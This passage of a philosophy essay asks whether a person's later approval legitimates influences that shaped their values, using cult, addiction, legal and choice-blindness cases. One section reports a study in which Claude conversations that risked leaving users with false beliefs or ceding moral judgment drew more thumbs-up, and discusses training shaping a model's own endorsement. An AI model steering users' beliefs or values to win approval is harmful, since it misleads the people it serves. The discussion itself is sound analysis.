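The problem is worse when the choice changes a person's core values. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, concede that the standard gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. If a government nudges a woman into having a child, she may approve as a mother, but she might equally have approved of staying childless had it nudged her the other way. They think comparing her welfare in the two lives might settle the matter, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, points out that she may approve only because the nudge changed her values, and looks for a different test.

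This concession is a bigger problem for policymakers than for the argument that endorsement is enough. A policymaker choosing between two nudges needs a way to rank them, and the standard doesn't provide one. The argument doesn't need a ranking, because both changes can be legitimate. But this means that if parents and childless people are both content, a government that wants more taxpayers can legitimately nudge everyone towards parenthood, and the people it has changed will have no complaint.

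### A contented convert and a grateful addict

Suppose a lonely student meets the members of a strict religious community. They visit him every evening, praise him constantly and discourage him from seeing his old friends, and within a year he shares their faith. Twenty years later he is still content. He has read the community's critics, knows how it recruits people and has turned down several chances to leave. He says he doesn't mind what the recruiters did. The faith is his own by Frankfurt's standard, and he also meets Sher's condition if he would give it up on finding good reason to. Telling him that he doesn't really believe would be insulting.

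The student would have approved just as warmly after his first year, before he had read any critics. If approval alone were enough, reading them would have added nothing, yet it seems to be much of the reason his later approval deserves respect. His contentment is also a better reason to leave his faith alone than to excuse the recruiters. They may have spent the same evenings flattering another student, who left after five years and hates them for it. If later approval determines whether the recruiting was legitimate, they treated one student legitimately and the other illegitimately, even though they did the same thing to both.

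Addiction seems to suit the argument better. A man's wife and brother tell him that he won't see his children until he enters a clinic. He goes, furious, and a year later he thanks them. They hardly changed his values if he was an unwilling addict, because they strengthened a desire he already sided with. But if he was a willing addict who saw nothing wrong with his life, they changed what he cares about against his wishes, and his thanks seem to justify what they did.

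But something other than the addict's thanks may justify the pressure. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* agrees that people with impaired judgment often appreciate interference later, but denies that interference needs their later consent. Suppose someone pulls a man back from an unsafe bridge and the man condemns the rescue. The rescuer shouldn't interfere again, but did nothing wrong the first time if nobody then knew the man would object. If the addict had died in a car crash on the way home from the clinic, his family's pressure would have been no less acceptable. Chwang can reply that the family reasonably expected the addict's consent, and that a reasonable expectation is enough. But then his actual endorsement only confirms that they judged him correctly. The addict may also be grateful for the clinic but never forgive his brother for using the children.

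### What critics have to deny

Everyone's values almost certainly have outside causes. A critic who required people to create their values from nothing would have to conclude that nobody's values are their own, and that Daniel's love of jazz is no more legitimate than Elsa's.

Hawkins questions people's authority over what is good for them. One example is Celie, the main character of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, whose husband beats her and tells her so often that she is stupid and ugly that she comes to believe it. Celie wants the beatings to stop, but she probably rates her life higher than readers do, because she expects so little for someone like herself. Hawkins argues that Celie lacks more than information, since some of the attitudes that need correcting are evaluative. To correct them, someone else must decide that Celie is worth more than she thinks. Readers do this without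 hesitation, but allowing it would also allow relatives who are certain that a nun is wasting her life to correct her values.

Mele, John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and other philosophers deny that only a person's present attitudes matter. They think processes such as brainwashing can deprive a person's approval of its usual authority. As Talbert observes, such a view can treat two people with identical psychologies differently because of their pasts. Applied to values, it might discount the convert's considered approval of his own faith while accepting the approval of a man who reached exactly the same beliefs alone in a library. Anyone who discounted the convert's approval would be overruling him about his own values, and would owe him an explanation of which pasts disqualify a person's approval.

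A less demanding objection is that other people may still have grounds for complaint even if the convert approves of the change. A critic can accept that the faith is his own, leave him to practise it, and still say that the recruiters shouldn't have cut a lonely student off from his friends. The critic then overrules the convert's judgment about what the recruiters did to him, but not about what he should care about. The convert may still resent this, since he may regard those evenings as the best thing that ever happened to him. The critic also has to say whom the recruiters wronged, since the convert is the obvious candidate and he says they did him no wrong. Perhaps they wronged the student as he was then, who might have wanted to keep his friends.

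## When the influence itself produces the endorsement

An endorsement of an influence is self-produced if it exists only because of that influence. The convert's endorsement may be an example. He says the recruiters did him no wrong, but they flattered him into a faith that taught him to see their flattery as kindness. Elsa's cult could go further and use its drugs to make her love the cult as well as the music.

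Relying on an endorsement that the influence itself produced looks circular. If an influence can make people approve of it, they will approve whether or not it was acceptable. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the influence was acceptable, and it also cannot make the influence acceptable. These two conclusions are easy to confuse, but each needs its own argument.

### Approval as evidence

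Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. Applied to approval, the rule is:

odds after hearing approval = odds before × (approval rate after acceptable influence ÷ approval rate after unacceptable influence)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets a likelihood ratio. Suppose 95% of people approve after an acceptable influence and 95% also approve after an unacceptable one. The ratio is then 1, so learning that someone approves doesn't change the odds. Interviewing a hundred approving members of Elsa's cult would be no more informative than interviewing one, because each approval would multiply the odds by 1.

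The table uses invented rates. Each row starts from even odds that the influence was acceptable, and anyone who doesn't approve counts as complaining.

| Approve after acceptable influence | Approve after unacceptable influence | Likelihood ratio | Chance it was acceptable if the person approves | Chance it was acceptable if the person complains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
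| 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.96 | 49% | 83% |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% | 9% |

How much a person's approval tells us about an influence depends on how often people approve of good influences and how often they approve of bad ones. If those rates are 80% and 20%, approval is good evidence that the influence was good. If they are 95% and 99%, a complaint is reassuring, because people complain more often about good influences, as when pupils grumble about a good teacher while cult members almost never grumble about their leader. If they are 99% and 90%, approval tells us almost nothing, but a complaint is a serious warning because it is ten times as likely after a bad influence.

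Uninformative approval isn't a sign of wrongdoing. If the ratio is 1, the reason to suspect the cult is the drugs, not Elsa's delight. The ratio also depends on exactly what the person has said and done. Members of a manipulative group are probably less likely to approve after twenty years than after one, so the convert's later approval may be informative, unless his community is good at preparing its members to dismiss critics.

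### Approval as permission

Someone who thinks endorsement is enough can accept all this and keep their view. Consent usually gives permission whether or not it is evidence that the thing agreed to is good. A man who gets a tattoo on a whim would have agreed to a worse one just as readily, so his agreement is no evidence of the tattoo's quality, but it still gives the tattooist permission. Perhaps Elsa's approval likewise makes the cult's treatment of her acceptable, even if it is no evidence that the treatment was good.

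The better reply is that having to get someone's permission restrains people only if they can't produce that permission themselves. If the cult needs Elsa's approval and owns a drug that creates it, the requirement doesn't stop the cult from doing anything it is able to do, and a stronger drug would let it do more. The case for endorsement began from the idea that people are the final authority on their own values. Here the cult decides what Elsa will approve of, so deferring to her approval amounts to deferring to the cult.

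This argument holds even if approval is good evidence. If the drug made people approve only of those who had treated them gently, Elsa's drugged approval would be excellent evidence that the cult had been gentle, but it still wouldn't be consent to being drugged.

The argument depends on the approval coming from the influence alone. If Elsa later left the cult, recovered and decided on reflection that she had no complaint, her approval would no longer come only from the cult's influence. Chwang's view that consent can come afterwards could then apply to her case.

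### Rulers who produce their own acceptance

The philosopher Bernard Williams applied a similar idea to governments. He argued that a state claiming authority over people owes them a justification for coercing them, and that its power alone doesn't provide one. The Spartans openly treated the Helots, whom they had enslaved, as enemies, so they were at war with them. But a state that calls such people its subjects and tells them it would be wrong to fight back has to explain why.

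Subjects may accept a bad justification for the state's power because the state has drilled them into accepting it. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, therefore adopts the "critical theory principle", on which acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power being justified. He thinks the principle clearly applies when people on the losing side of a racial or sexual hierarchy accept the doctrine that keeps them there, but he admits that it is hard in general to say what "produced by" means.

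Williams had discussed the same test in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), where he imagined disadvantaged people asking why they believe their society is just. They believe it because their instructors said so, and they trust the instructors because they think the society that appointed them is just. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, compares this to relying on a source to establish its own reliability. The instructors also have an obvious motive to teach this, whether or not it is true. According to Williams, people who discover that somebody's power is the *sole* reason they accept a moral claim have no reason to go on accepting it. The word "sole" matters because power has some part in nearly everything people learn.

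Aytac objects that the principle condemns some acceptance that involves no domination. In one example, a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders. Everyone else comes to feel a bond with the ruler, and these insiders accept the ruler's claim to govern purely because of that bond. This is plausible, since psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when the division into groups is trivial. The insiders' acceptance fails the test because the ruler's coercive power produced it, yet the ruler coerced only the outsiders. Similarly, if a police officer arrests a violent man, a neighbour may start going out late at night and become careless about other dangers. The officer's power has then distorted the neighbour's beliefs, even though the officer didn't use it on the neighbour.

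One might answer that the ruler has taken away the insiders' ability to judge fairly. Aytac replies that the ruler may well share their bias and so gain no advantage over them, unlike a propagandist who knows what the public isn't hearing. The proposed remedy is to discount acceptance only if the power that produced it was also exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept. Acceptance produced by indoctrination in compulsory schools, or by censorship that keeps people ignorant, would still not count.

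The by-product in this example harms the outsiders, and Aytac doesn't think the insiders reason well. They would have accepted the ruler's claim whatever its merits, so their acceptance, like a drilled subject's, is worthless as evidence. But Aytac argues that a person's acceptance can be poor evidence without that person having been mistreated, and that seems right.

The amendment is harder to apply outside politics, because influence on values often involves no coercion. Nobody coerced Finley into loving jazz. Aytac counts a state's use of power to keep people from information they need as indirect coercion, and the company running a video platform knows far more than its viewers about why they are seeing a particular clip. But unlike a state, the company has no police, and calling its silence coercion uses the word well beyond its usual meaning.

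Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, doubts that anyone can apply Williams's principle reliably. Newey reads it as a test of whether people would still accept a regime if it had not used force on them. A citizen whom the state indoctrinated as a child might have lived many different lives without the indoctrination, and in some of them she supports the regime anyway. Nothing settles which of these lives to compare with her real one. Newey suspects that people answer according to their politics, so that those who already dislike a regime conclude that its supporters' acceptance isn't genuine.

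The same difficulty arises for Elsa, who might have heard jazz on the radio and loved it without the cult's help. But she would have been much less likely to approve of being drugged on her own. Asking whether the person would have approved of the *methods* anyway, rather than the result, often gives a clearer answer.

### Dworkin's limit on endorsement

Ronald Dworkin faced the problem in his theory of the good life. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he holds that people benefit only from lives they endorse, a view known as the endorsement constraint. On this view, making an unbeliever pray every day doesn't give them a better life, even if prayer is valuable. Will Kymlicka similarly holds that a life goes better only if the person leads it "from the inside", by their own beliefs about value.

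The constraint seems to protect people from governments that want to improve them, but it could also encourage those governments to act first and win approval later. A state might ban a pastime, wait until people had lost their taste for it, and then point to their endorsement. Dworkin allows some of this, as when children are made to practice music and are later glad of it. But he excludes endorsement that comes from hypnosis, brainwashing or fear. More generally, changing people doesn't improve their lives if the method weakened their ability to reflect critically on whether the change was good. He thought threats of criminal punishment weaken this ability, so even sincere conversions under such threats don't count.

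*Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994), a critique of Dworkin, calls these limits arbitrary. It argues that Dworkin concentrates on profound convictions and overlooks that many convictions are fairly unreflective, and how far the law inevitably shapes people's convictions. If an unreflective belief picked up from neighbours can count as endorsement, it isn't obvious why one picked up from the criminal law can't.

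The circularity argument gives Dworkin a partial defence. People who are frightened enough will convert to whatever the frightening party prefers, so their conversion doesn't support one creed over another, and it would be strange to treat it as a genuine judgement of their new lives. But his claim about criminal punishment is too sweeping, because threats differ greatly in how much thinking they prevent. A driver who starts wearing a seat belt to avoid a fine can still think clearly about seat belts, and may come to approve of the law because of what happened to a cousin.

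Sládeček (2021) argues in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* that a state may lead people to endorse better activities, but not through manipulation or deceit. People must be able to say that they changed their minds in the light of new evidence and that both the earlier and the later choice were their own. His example is a community in which girls who want higher education risk remaining unmarried, losing their families or being expelled. Some of the girls endorse the custom. Sládeček thinks the state may still offer them other options, argue that the tradition is flawed and press the community to change. But he thinks the state shouldn't punish girls for choosing the traditional role if they know about other careers and could really pursue them. Both groups might describe their approval in the same words, but Sládeček treats it differently because different conditions produced it.

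Wilkinson raises another problem for Dworkin, arguing that the endorsement constraint gives no sensible answer when people change their minds about the value of their lives. If a man despises his years as a monk and later treasures them, the constraint doesn't determine whether those years were good for him. Excluding approval that came about in the wrong way wouldn't help, since he might have formed both opinions in acceptable ways.

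### How courts ask the question

English judges have decided similar cases about gifts. In *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807), a widow had transferred property to a clergyman who managed her affairs, and to his family. She later wanted it back, and Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, set the transfer aside. He thought the question was "how the intention was produced", not whether she had known what she was doing.

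This became a leading statement of the doctrine of undue influence, which lets people undo transactions they entered willingly but under another person's influence. *Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is the doctrine's best-known religious case. Miss Allcard became a full member of an Anglican sisterhood in 1871. Its rules required poverty and strict obedience, and forbade members to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. Over the next few years she gave the superior, Miss Skinner, money and stock worth about £7,000. She left in 1879 and in 1885 sued to recover her property.

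The Court of Appeal accepted that Miss Allcard had wanted to make the gifts, and found that nobody had tricked her. It still held that she could originally have recovered them, because Miss Skinner had great power over her and Miss Allcard had received no independent advice. In those circumstances the law presumes undue influence, and the recipient has to show that the giver exercised a free and independent will. Lord Justice Lindley explained that a small gift wouldn't raise the presumption, but a gift too large to explain by ordinary motives such as friendship or charity would.

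Miss Allcard still lost, by two judges to one, because she didn't sue until about six years after leaving the sisterhood. By then she was free of its control and able to take advice, so the majority treated her inaction as acceptance. The court gave considerable weight to this silence but none to the approval she had expressed as a member, which fits both parts of the circularity argument. That approval came from a relationship that would have produced it anyway, but the superior's power couldn't explain her later silence.

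The doctrine also doesn't require proof of what would have happened without the influence. Lord Eldon didn't need to know whether the widow might have been as generous to another clergyman. Once the relationship and the size of the gift give enough cause for concern, the recipient must dispel that concern.

Courts can do this partly because their task is narrow. They examine particular transactions and can order someone to return railway stock, but nobody could have restored Miss Allcard's old outlook. A gift also has a date, and she left on a clear date, after which her opinion began to count. The convert in the strict religious community has never left, so he has no such date. If only approval from outside the community counted, he would have to give up his faith to prove that he had come to it properly.

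### Defending answers they never gave

The circularity argument assumes that influence can create sincere approval. Brainwashing and magic drugs appear mostly in philosophers' thought experiments, but psychologists in Sweden have produced a similar effect with paper and glue. They call it choice blindness, people's failure to notice that what they appear to have chosen isn't what they chose.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a form attached to a clipboard. Some people rated general principles, while others rated statements on topical issues, such as large-scale government monitoring of email and internet traffic. Some of the statements were printed on a patch that stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants turned the page, exposing reversed versions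 underneath. A person who had agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out several answers, including two altered ones, and explain them.

Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Just over half argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of a view they had held a few minutes earlier. Many of their arguments were coherent.

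Hall and colleagues later tested voters during the campaign for Sweden's 2010 general election, a contest between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. They asked voters about issues that divided the coalitions, secretly altered the answers to put each person in the opposite camp, and invited the voters to discuss them. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted an overall score that placed them in the opposite camp. Afterwards, 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, whereas at most 10% of voters appeared open to a switch in ordinary polls.

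*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these changes last. In the first experiment, 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for the altered answers than among those who had only confirmed them. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. People who did better on tests of analytical skill corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics didn't.

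Suppose people accept nearly all their unaltered answers and half of the altered ones. If an answer is equally likely to be genuine or altered, hearing the participant stand by it raises the probability that it is genuine from 50% to about 67%. With the election study's detection rate, the probability rises to only about 56%. Hearing people defend a view as their own is therefore some evidence that they held it before, but much weaker evidence than one would expect.

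The experiments don't fully reproduce Elsa's case. Participants endorsed the altered answers but had no opinion of the trick, because they hadn't noticed it. A view about surveillance is also shallower than a religion, and people may correct alterations to their deepest commitments more often. A week is also a short time. But the larger shift among those who gave arguments should worry anyone who relies on testimony, because asking a new convert to explain why he believes may strengthen the belief he is supposed to be reporting.

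### Thumbs up for the chatbot

Some influences improve through feedback on what people approve of. Developers have long trained chatbots partly on users' ratings of their replies, and it matters which qualities earn high ratings.

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude models graded the conversations for three risks: that a user might come away with false beliefs about the world, leave moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make decisions that ought to express the user's own values. On a test set, more than 95% of the grades were within one level of those given by people.

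A severe risk of false belief appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe forms of the other two risks were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. When the researchers included moderate risks, the rate rose to about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users who left moral judgments to the chatbot nearly always did so on purpose. They asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they had behaved badly, and they seldom disputed the answer.

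To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers graded more than 500,000 others, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This resembles the row of the table in which unacceptable influence gets slightly more approval than acceptable influence. Ratings were also above average for conversations with signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or taken on moral judgments that weren't really theirs.

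That last result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the researchers often recognised such cases by the user's regret, and regretful users naturally give poor ratings. Some people, for example, sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and then complained "it wasn't me". A user who was happy that their values had shifted would leave no such sign. In the December conversations the researchers found no confirmed case of distorted moral judgment, but they warn against taking this as evidence that none occurred. Their method had to rely on the person's own complaint, and a fully successful influence would prevent that complaint.

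The ratings also have more innocent explanations. Someone who asks for a firm opinion may be pleased simply to get one. Users rated whole conversations, nobody knows how they would have rated different replies, and people who leave ratings aren't typical. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during a chatbot's training, on 360 prompts designed to invite risky replies. It didn't favour such replies much, but it didn't discourage them either. Because the study looked at single conversations, it can't show whether anyone's values changed permanently.

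Anthropic has also commented on the opposite case, in which people shape an AI system's values and the system approves. In January 2026 the company published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have and which it also uses in training. Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse these values on reflection. But it acknowledges that training on the text shapes Claude's endorsement, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the company has got things right. It says it wants to know where Claude disagrees and that its decisions could change as a result.

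It makes sense to give disagreement more weight than agreement if training pushes hard towards agreement. In the table's row with approval rates of 99% and 90%, approval raises the chance that the influence was acceptable only from 50% to 52%, whereas a complaint lowers it to 9%. But a complaint is strong evidence only if the training is unlikely to have produced it. A text that invites disagreement may also teach a model to express mild disagreement, and polite reservations would then be no stronger evidence than polite agreement.

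### What would set ordinary upbringing apart

Childhood poses a problem for anyone who discounts an endorsement because the influence being endorsed produced it. A woman whose parents taught her to value honesty is likely to approve of that teaching, largely because of the teaching itself. If that disqualified her approval, it would also disqualify nearly everyone's approval of the values they were raised with.

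Williams saw this difficulty in politics. He thought it naive to regard political convictions as products of pure moral reason, because they come from history and from an obscure mixture of beliefs, passions and interests. But he saw no reason to give them up, since people would then have no convictions or somebody else's. So his principle can't discount a conviction merely because a person's surroundings caused it.

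One difference is whether the person could have come to disapprove. Adults often complain about their upbringing, and presumably those whose parents beat them complain more. If so, the likelihood ratio for a contented adult is above 1, and her contentment is some evidence that she was treated well. She also grew up with classmates, relatives and library books that could have turned her against her parents' values. A group that cuts its members off from old friends, or forbids them to take outside advice, removes the things that might have led them to complain. It may do this even if everything it teaches is true.

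Another difference is whether the approval now rests on something other than the influence. Newey points out that schools may use compulsion to teach Boyle's law (at constant temperature, doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume) without invalidating pupils' acceptance of it. This is surely because a pupil can later seal the end of a syringe, press the plunger and feel the gas push back. The belief began with the teacher's authority but no longer has to depend on it. Sládeček similarly describes compulsory schooling as imposing activities that children don't yet value, while also introducing them to more options than they would meet at home and helping them understand why those options are worth having.

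We have no way to test a value apart from the influence that may have produced it. Someone who was made to read Shakespeare at school can return to the plays and find them magnificent, but school may have trained the taste they are judging with. The cult could also tell Elsa to go and listen for herself, and she would hear something wonderful. Returning to the thing one values is a better check when people with different histories find value in it too. Even then, their agreement would count in favour of jazz, but it wouldn't justify drugging people to make them like it.

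Parents also differ from a cult in that they don't need a child's later approval to justify teaching it to be honest. A child needs bringing up, and somebody has to do it. That justification remains even if we discount the grown child's approval. Elsa was an adult when she met the cult, and it had no comparable duty to form her character. If her approval doesn't excuse what the cult did, it is hard to see what else would.

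A workable test would therefore have to consider whether the influence left the person able to object and what their approval is now based on, not just whether it had an outside cause. The philosopher John Christman suggests asking whether people would reject a value if they learned how they came to hold it. But Elsa already knows about the drugs, and the cult may have taught her to be grateful for them.

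## Judging an endorsement by how the value was formed

Christman himself had noticed this kind of difficulty in a proposal by the philosopher Robert Young. Young held that people govern themselves if, once they learn how society formed their desires, they can either get free of those desires or identify with them. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman objects that severe enough conditioning could control what people identify with even after they learn where a desire came from. Checking that a person's desires fit together doesn't help either, because brainwashers could have made the person's whole life coherent. Christman therefore asks what the person did, or would have done, while the desire was forming.

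### Christman's three conditions

Christman's subject is autonomy, or self-government. He wants to know when a desire is a person's own, so that they govern themselves by acting on it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. they did not resist its development when they paid attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
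2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance, or would have explained it;
3. the self-reflection involved is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Minimal rationality requires only that the person's beliefs not obviously contradict one another and that their preferences be consistent, so that someone who prefers jazz to opera and opera to folk also prefers jazz to folk.

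*Barriers to Self-Rule* (Wald 2010) retells a story of Mele's that shows how the conditions work. Ann and Beth are philosophy professors. (This Beth is not the sweet-natured woman who kills George.) Ann is extremely industrious, while Beth enjoys many other things and spends less time on philosophy. The dean wants more work from Beth and hires brainwashers, who secretly make her values identical to Ann's. The two women now care about the same things to the same degree, and both presumably approve of their devotion to work. Frankfurt, who denied that history matters, would have to treat them alike.

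Christman's conditions distinguish Ann from Beth. Suppose Ann's devotion to philosophy grew over years of study, and she saw her other interests fade and let it happen. Nobody drugged or frightened her into accepting this, so nothing inhibited her reflection. Her beliefs were consistent, and she wasn't telling herself that she loved philosophy to avoid thinking about an unhappy marriage, so she meets the conditions. Beth didn't notice her values changing, so the first condition depends on whether she would have resisted if she had known about the brainwashers. She was happy with her life and surely would have resisted, so she fails that condition.

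Elsa's case is different, because she may have known what the cult was doing and gone along with it. Wald describes a similar convert, who knows that a cult leader's speeches are making him want to obey but doesn't resist, because fasting and lack of sleep have clouded his reasoning. He and Elsa meet the first condition but not the requirement that nothing inhibit self-reflection.

Christman accepts that no method of forming a desire fails automatically. A man hypnotised into wanting to kill the president would have resisted had he noticed, but a smoker may ask for hypnosis in order to quit. Christman says he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form their desires by whatever process a critic names. His conditions therefore leave the decision to the person as they were when the desire was forming. This avoids the circularity in Beth's case, since the dean had no control over what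 she would have thought of his plan beforehand.

### When a desire outlives the decision to have it

Mele accepts that history matters but thinks other things matter too. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) recounts Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to become addicted to heroin so that she can study addiction from the inside. Once addicted, she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to get rid of the desire at once, but can't. Alice meets all three of Christman's conditions, because they concern only how the desire developed, yet she clearly no longer governs it.

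Mele suggested that a person has a desire autonomously only if they can shed it or don't rationally judge that they should. Christman told Mele privately that he would also require the person to be minimally rational in the present. This requirement doesn't help with Alice, because her present judgment is perfectly rational.

Weimer thinks Mele's addition is too weak. He imagines another addict with great willpower and access to a good clinic, who could give up heroin if she decided to, but heroin keeps her from ever considering it. Weimer would also require that people be able to recognise when new evidence gives them reason to reconsider their values. He doesn't require that they be able to drop their values at will, since a devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children and have no reason to try.

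Alice's case is a stronger objection to Christman's account of autonomy than to using his conditions as a test of legitimacy. She was thinking clearly when she chose the process that made her want heroin, and her later regret doesn't change that. But she didn't agree to keep the desire forever when she agreed to acquire it.

Under Mele's own historical condition, as Weimer explains it, a value isn't authentically a person's if it arrived by bypassing their capacities for controlling their mental life and they are now practically unable to shed it. The condition makes an exception for bypassing that the person arranged, which would cover the smoker's hypnosis. Beth's new values fail this test if they are as firmly fixed as Ann's. We don't have to guess what she would have said to the brainwashers, but we do have to know what counts as bypassing, which is easy to judge in stories about brainwashers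 and much harder with flattery or a video platform.

### Loving the piano and hating the teacher

Christman (1993) replied to Mele in *Defending Historical Autonomy*. He widened his own account to cover values and character traits as well as desires, and he admitted two weaknesses in it.

One problem is that what a person would have done can depend on irrelevant accidents. Finley paid no attention to how the video platform was creating their love of jazz. If they had looked into it one evening after reading an angry article about technology companies, Finley might have deleted the app. On another evening, they might have shrugged and watched the next clip. The same love of jazz would then be autonomous or not depending on which evening we imagine.

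The other weakness is that people can value an ability and hate how they acquired it. Christman says he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of his "crotchety old teacher". A pupil who would have resisted those methods fails the 1991 conditions, no matter how much they now value being able to play.

Christman's later essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, offers a different test. People are autonomous with respect to a trait if they would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on how it came about. To be alienated from a trait is to feel constricted by it, as if by an outside force, and to want to reject it. Suppose a woman is devoted to revolutionary politics only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow the devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous. Because the test concerns a person's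 attitude to the trait in light of its history, rather than to the history itself, the pianist can condemn the teacher and still value the piano autonomously. The test also doesn't require people to approve of themselves wholeheartedly, and they can regard some of their traits with ironic acceptance.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the version in Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. In that version, the person must be able to act on the value and reflect critically on it. It must also be true that if they reflected at length, under a variety of conditions and knowing the value's history, they would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of their life. Requiring a variety of conditions helps in Finley's case, because a single bad evening no longer decides the result.

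Quante objects that the test is too weak because it seems to exclude only alienation so deep that a person cannot give others even a minimally settled account of themselves. Many people are somewhere between that state and wholehearted approval, and the test passes all of them. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to relying on imagined reflection, since someone who had never asked how to live could count as fully autonomous. Other people would also have to work out what that person would think, although Christman wants people to speak for themselves. Both objections seem fair, but the reviewer's is more serious for legitimacy because a cult can invoke imagined reflection as easily as idealised endorsement.

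Elsa doesn't feel alienated from jazz, so Christman has to rely on a further condition. The imagined reflection must be free of factors that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation, or an education that leaves almost no room for questions. This condition excludes Elsa's approval while she is still taking the cult's drugs.

It is less clear that it excludes Beth's. Her brainwashers changed what she values but left her able to think as clearly as Ann. If she learns what happened, she may be furious with the dean and still glad of her new devotion, because by Ann's standards she wasted a lot of time in her old life. Weimer suspects that pairs like these will be hard to tell apart with any test based on a person's present psychology. Christman could answer that Beth's new values distort her reflection by guaranteeing a favourable verdict, but Ann's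 values guarantee the same verdict. To say that only Beth's reflection is distorted, he would have to ask how each woman acquired her standards. The 1991 conditions didn't have this problem, because they depended on Beth's attitudes before she was brainwashed.

### Where the questions stop

Asking how people acquired their standards starts a regress like the one Cyr described for character. Suppose Ann accepted her growing love of philosophy because she respected learning. For her acceptance to count, her respect for learning should presumably be her own too. If she acquired that respect at school and accepted it because she wanted to please her father, we have to ask about that wish as well. Each question takes us further back in her life, until we reach infancy, when she had no standards.

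This regress assumes that whatever makes a desire autonomous must itself be autonomous, which the philosopher Robert Noggle calls the *ab initio* ("from the beginning") requirement. Wald argues that Christman's account is committed to this requirement and can't satisfy it. A baby has no standards by which to judge its upbringing. There is also no answer to what it would have wanted without an upbringing, since no human develops without one. The grown child's standards came from the upbringing itself. Brainwashers, for example, could teach a child to value only obedience to God and to think brainwashing acceptable whenever it produces obedience.

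Wald considers several possible solutions. Some desires, such as hunger, depend little on upbringing, but they are too crude to judge an upbringing by. It also isn't obvious that hunger is more truly a person's own than a love of music. Knowledge of the world doesn't solve the problem either. A woman can discover that her teachers punished independent thinking, but she must already care about independent thinking to hold it against them. One could appeal to objective facts about which upbringings are acceptable, but those facts would settle the matter, so there would be no point in asking what the person thinks.

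Christman agrees that nobody is self-made, but he thinks his ban on distorting factors stops the regress. This reply is better than Wald allows, because it requires only that people's reflection could have gone either way, not that they chose their standards. Many people do come to reject much of what their parents taught them, but the child whose brainwashers taught it to approve of brainwashing can't. A rule against rigged reflection can therefore separate the worst upbringings from ordinary ones, though it still fails to separate Beth from Ann, for the reason already given.

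Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, avoids the regress by requiring only that people lack a certain kind of bad history. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values, any of which she can shed. If such a being is possible, Mele sees no reason why her values couldn't be her own, although she has never chosen or done anything. It would follow that people don't need a good history for their values to be their own.

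Mele is thinking of changes like the one that made the sweet-natured Beth a killer. On his view she isn't responsible for the killing, because the manipulators overturned values she was responsible for having, and the new ones left her effectively unable to do anything else. His condition therefore doesn't apply to a child whom the same manipulators raised from birth, because that child never had a settled character for them to overturn.

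### Selves that didn't create themselves

Noggle responds by rejecting the *ab initio* requirement. In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), he compares an autonomous person to a state under its legitimate government. A foreign army or a domestic usurper can overthrow a government, and an addiction or a phobia can similarly take control of a person from within. This raises the question of what a person's legitimate government is.

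According to Wald's account of the chapter, Noggle's answer is a core of stable desires and values by which people judge their less settled ones. Noggle calls this core "the ultimate court of appeal". The core can direct its own change, as when someone finds that two deep commitments conflict and gives one up for the sake of the other. A head injury or indoctrination can also change the core, but the core doesn't direct those changes, so the result isn't authentic.

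It follows that nothing can violate a child's autonomy before the child has a core, because there is nothing yet to override. The core also can't be inauthentic once it has formed, because there is no deeper self that it could conflict with. The questions about Ann's standards stop at whatever core had formed in her by the end of childhood, which she didn't create and didn't need to create.

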